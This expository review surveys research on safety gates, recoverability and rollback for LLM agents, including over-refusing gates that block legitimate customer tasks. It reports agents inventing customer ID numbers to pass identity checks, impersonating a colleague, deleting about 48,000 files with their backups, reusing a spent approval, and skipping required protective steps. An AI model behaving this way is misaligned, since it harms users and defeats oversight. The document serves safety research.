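A gate can prevent violations and still leave the user's task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a case in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both correctly and safely in most settings.

The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. *The Verifier Tax* reports them more carefully than the review does. The gate intercepted *up to* 94% of rule-breaking actions, so 94% is the best result rather than the typical one. The figure of under 5% applies to most of the settings, which may not include the one where the gate intercepted 94%.

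Agents rarely found another way to finish a task after a refusal. The recovery rate was 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks and close to zero on complex shop tasks. When agents completed tasks, they often did so unsafely, mainly by inventing a customer's identification number to get past the identity check.

This failure differs in kind from the car's. The refusals probably did no harm, since a customer service system can usually wait. The agent was in a recoverable state but failed to find a next step, and a fallback that only refuses didn't provide one. The invented numbers are a problem of missing state. A gate that receives only a plausible number can't check whether the customer supplied it, but one that also receives the conversation could.

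Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings. Stronger agents might recover from a refusal much more often than these two did. But the study shows why a developer should count safely completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

### Judging the whole trajectory

Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that checking actions one at a time misses the most important failures, because a series of permitted actions can break a rule that no single action breaks. They give two examples:

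- An agent that divides up the capacity of a 5G network gradually gives less priority to the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but the emergency service then misses its deadline for recovering.
- A hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each has a good reason, but together they violate a rule about how long patients must stay under observation.

Nobody attacks the system in either case. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a gate has to check the *trajectory*, the whole course of events, against the written rules. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a method.

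The examples support the conclusion, but they don't rule out checking one action at a time. The hospital's gate could keep a running record of observation time and refuse a discharge that would break the rule. With this record in the state, checking the next state would be enough, as it was for the split payments. It would not be enough for the network, because restoring capacity takes time and the agent can reach a dead end before it misses the deadline. A gate that checked only the trajectory so far would miss this. The gate has to refuse any change that would leave the service unable to recover in time, and it needs the dynamics to identify such a change.

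### Objections about open environments

One objection to using the method on the open web is that nobody knows the web's dynamics. A shop can change its prices, and a stranger can answer an email in any way. ReGuard learned in simulators that reliably reported whether each run ended in failure, but its developers say many tasks have no such simulator. Even where one exists, nobody has a bound on how far a simulated shop differs from a real one, so an engineer can't add a safety margin to cover the difference, as they could for a bounded error in a car's brakes.

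For some rules, the gate doesn't need to predict the web. If an agent can pay only with a prepaid card holding £100, it can't spend more than £100, however shops and strangers behave. The gate controls the one quantity that the rule depends on and can treat everything else as a disturbance. The guarantee covers only how much the agent spends, so the agent could still spend £20 on something illegal.

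Narrow tasks also help when the gate can't observe the whole state. A gate for refunds can look up the order in the shop's own records instead of relying on the agent's account of it, but if an agent has access to a whole computer, its gate can't list everything that might matter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in their own system, the possible combinations multiply as an agent gets access to more tools, and the model may no longer match what the system really does.

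Sometimes no harmless fallback exists. If an agent has cancelled a family's flights and not yet booked new ones, refusing every further action leaves the family stranded. A designer can often avoid such states by changing the order of the steps, for example by requiring the agent to reserve the new seats first. Undoing an action may also serve as a fallback, if the action is reversible. In an emergency or a negotiation with a deadline, however, waiting may itself cause the failure.

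The hardest objection is that rules against failure are often too vague, like "don't embarrass the company", to define a safe set the way "don't exceed $50" does. Language models can't yet be relied on to make such rules precise. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a gate that enforces it perfectly still doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the intended rule.

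The examples from Lotfi and colleagues suggest that the method has the best chance in telecoms and hospitals, which already have written standards that engineers can formalise, some with explicit time limits. Even there, a proof covers only the rules someone wrote down, so an agent that finds a harmful action outside them will pass every check. Training also fixes ReGuard's rule, so a team that wanted to enforce a different one might have to train it again. Training the shopping version took 150 hours on one graphics card.

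## Does being able to undo actions make a state recoverable?

Some gates for software agents approve actions that the agent can undo and block all others. An action can pass this test but fail a test of recoverability, and vice versa.

Shutting a machine down for good is irreversible, but it leads to a permanently safe state unless the rules require the machine to keep running. For example, a company that scraps an old robot can't get it back, and the robot can no longer run anyone over.

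The opposite case, in which a reversible action makes failure unavoidable, is more dangerous. Suppose an agent that manages a server room switches off the cooling to save electricity. The room is at 22 °C and warms by 1 °C a minute, and the servers fail above 35 °C. The agent can switch the cooling back on at any time, but the cooling takes 15 minutes to start working and the room reaches 35 °C in 13, so the servers fail even if the agent reverses its decision immediately. If the cooling restarted in 5 minutes, the agent would have 8 minutes to switch it back on.

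Sometimes the harm happens before anyone can undo the action. An agent that publishes a patient's medical record can delete the page a minute later, but anyone who read the record still knows what it contained.

### When undoing is enough

In automated planning, programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action a reversible if some sequence of actions π leads back to the state s in which the program took it:

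π(a(s)) = s.

Reversible actions are safe in systems where a state is a list of facts and nothing changes until the program acts. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) explains that if every action has an inverse, the program can always retrace its steps, so no action can put the goal out of reach. Some actions without an inverse are also harmless, including certain ones that a plan needs at most once.

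A server room keeps changing while the agent decides. Undoing can still make a state recoverable there, because a way back to a recoverable state through safe states only is a kind of escape plan. But the undo has to restore everything that matters for safety, and it usually restores only part of it. The cooling comes back on, but the room is hotter than before. A designer who relies on undoing therefore has to check four conditions:

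- The earlier state was recoverable. Cancelling a purchase doesn't help if interest would have taken the debt over its limit anyway.
- The undo finishes in time.
- Every state on the way back is safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) builds this into a method for exploring unknown surroundings, which requires a route back through safe states.
- The world has not moved on in a way that makes the old state unavailable or no longer safe.

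Physical systems often don't meet these conditions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that learning algorithms tend to assume a system can eventually get from any state to any other, but most physical systems would break first.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, reversing them may take repeated attempts. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes weak reversal, which might lead back to the starting state, from strong reversal, which can end only there. Even strong reversal doesn't limit the number of attempts. If a robot locks a door and the lock jams half the time when the robot tries to open it, the robot can keep trying, but its battery may run out before the door opens.

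Requiring an exact return can also hide the difference between a small effect and a large one. In a test from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), a simulated agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a longer path, the agent can push the box back afterwards, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can't return to the exact starting state. A penalty for losing that state is the same on both paths, so it gives the agent no reason to take the longer one. The paper proposes a penalty that grows with the size of the loss.

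### How agent systems classify actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| The action | Example | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | read a file | idempotent | R0 | act |
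| has an exact inverse | create a file | reversible | R1 | act, then notify |
| has an acceptable remedy at a known cost | book a ticket | compensable | R2 | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| needs another person or open-ended effort to repair | change access rights | – | R3 | ask every time |
| has no remedy | delete the only copy of some data | irreversible | R4 | never act alone |

Programmers normally call an action *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Switching a light on is idempotent in that sense, but Zhai and colleagues would not put it in the first class because it changes the world.

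The two systems classify sending an email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of information to outsiders as irreversible. The right class depends on the safety rule. A correction is enough if guests must end up with the right date, but not if the email revealed a guest list that had to stay secret.

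Agent systems treat each class of action differently. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a system that holds reversible changes in a buffer until it confirms or discards them, and sends irreversible ones through a separate approval process. For compensable actions, many designs use the *saga*, a method from database research that splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses sagas and requires explicit authorisation for actions that have no compensating step.

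These mechanisms are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The classes also leave out time. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until noon and impossible to cancel afterwards, so a gate that stores one class per tool will be wrong for part of the day.

### Restoring the agent's memory

Many agent frameworks save *checkpoints*, copies of the agent's progress that it can return to after a crash. A checkpoint usually includes the agent's records and perhaps some local files. Restoring one gives the agent its old memory but leaves the outside world as it is now, so the whole system doesn't return to an earlier state.

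*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. An agent transfers $500 to Bob, and then a service that Bob controls sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. Banks often catch repeated payments by their reference numbers, but the agent generates a new number, so Bob receives $1,000. In tests with simulated services, all ten trials that restored the checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, while none of the ten without a restore did.

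A restored agent can also regain an approval it has already used. In another test, the agent deleted one customer's data with a manager's single-use approval. After a restore, it used the same approval to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals. The remedy is to keep that record where a rollback can't reach it. Zheng and colleagues propose such a log for all irreversible calls but have not yet built it.

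Restoring only the outside world causes the reverse problem. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that the agent's notes may then describe changes that no longer exist.

Later work can also depend on the step that an agent wants to undo. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that picks a meeting time from three people's calendars and sends invitations before the calendar data turns out to be out of date. The system can roll back the choice of time, but the invitations have already gone out. DART allows a partial rollback only if no completed step has used the result being undone, and otherwise runs the whole task again. Yang and colleagues call a full rerun safe but wasteful, although it would not withdraw the first invitations either.

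*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model made these judgments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also describes a separate run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed.

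### Looking for an inverse before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that blocks any change it can't find a good enough way to undo. For each service, a person first writes a catalogue of which tools reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes a tool call, POLAR uses the catalogue and the current records to assemble a sequence of undo steps.

Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a compensating step loses points for what it can't restore, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. A sequence with steps at 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855 and passes, but adding an irreversible step would lower its score to 0.

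Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron-9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
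| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The two models that did best on airline tasks without a gate did worse with one. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations. These actions are hard to reverse but not necessarily unsafe, and they may be what the customer wanted.

Even the airline gains may not come from the search for an inverse. Kang and colleagues tried a version that had no usable inverses for the airline and so refused almost every change. This version raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. The reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented. An approval also doesn't show that the next state is recoverable, because POLAR doesn't simulate the state after the action or test the undo steps.

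### Testing whether the undo works

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, the agent must be able to write it back on its own, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

An action can destroy the records needed to undo it. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports a developer's account of an accident with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. While clearing a test copy of a project, the agent followed 614 folder links to the developer's working files. In under two minutes, it deleted about 48,000 of those files, along with the saved versions needed to restore them. A backup that the agent could not write to would have survived.

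Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's edit to a file after a colleague had edited it too. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. The agent then undid its action by deleting the table, which deleted the row too. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the old state would not have revealed the loss.

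Their classification covers 536 tools and labels 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. These labels are drafts. Sufi and an AI assistant reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75.

The class can also depend on what the agent has already done. A web request may be harmless at the start of a session, but once the agent has read private data, the same request could leak it. Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate that tracks earlier actions to recorded runs, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have caught 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

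### A recovery point with no way forward

In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose that agent systems treat recovery as an explicit decision with three parts. The system chooses a *recovery point*, the saved state to resume from, and a *recovery route*, such as retrying or making a new plan. It then decides whether to allow that combination. They define recoverability as the ability to make this decision correctly, so it is a property of the system, not of a state.

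A system may have a good recovery point but no permitted way to return to it. Suppose an agent has an approved version of a document and then loses its connection while sending an order to a supplier. The approved version is still valid, but the agent doesn't know whether the order went through. Retrying could place the order twice, so the agent has to check with the supplier or stop.

The newest checkpoint can also be the wrong one to restore. In four scripted tests and 20 with real files, the newest saved version had failed a check or lost its approval. A system that always restored the newest checkpoint chose that version every time. It later repaired the result, so every final document passed, and checking only the final documents would have missed the mistake.

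In a further test, Zhang and Liu's controller had to decide whether to continue. In some cases the evidence for every recovery point had expired, and in others an unresolved outside effect ruled out every route. The controller decided correctly in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and the evidence, so the test shows that the controller follows its rules but doesn't show whether it can work out which checkpoints to trust.

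Withholding permission is safe only if waiting is safe. If the agent in the server room crashes after switching off the cooling, and the recovery system correctly finds no permitted route and stops, the servers will still overheat and fail.

### Staying safe during recovery

An agent that runs into a fault may drop a safety step to get the task done. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks that required a protective step, such as copying a file before editing it or scanning a document before uploading it, and then made the tools fail. Agents lost the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the fault hit the protective step, compared with 9 of 247 when faults were random. In 39 of the 50 runs where protection was lost, the agent still completed the task.

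The faults explain only part of the problem, since the agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no fault. In a follow-up experiment, agents planned to go ahead without protection 68 times even after a trustworthy check had shown them that it was missing.

Ma and colleagues address this with a gate called ARGUS, which attaches each rule to the effect rather than to a particular tool or plan. An agent may use a different tool to copy the file, but the copy must exist before the edit, because a later copy would back up the wrong version. In a separate experiment, the runs without the gate had 97 losses of protection, and the 576 runs with it had none.

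After a fault, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when it also pointed to permitted alternatives.
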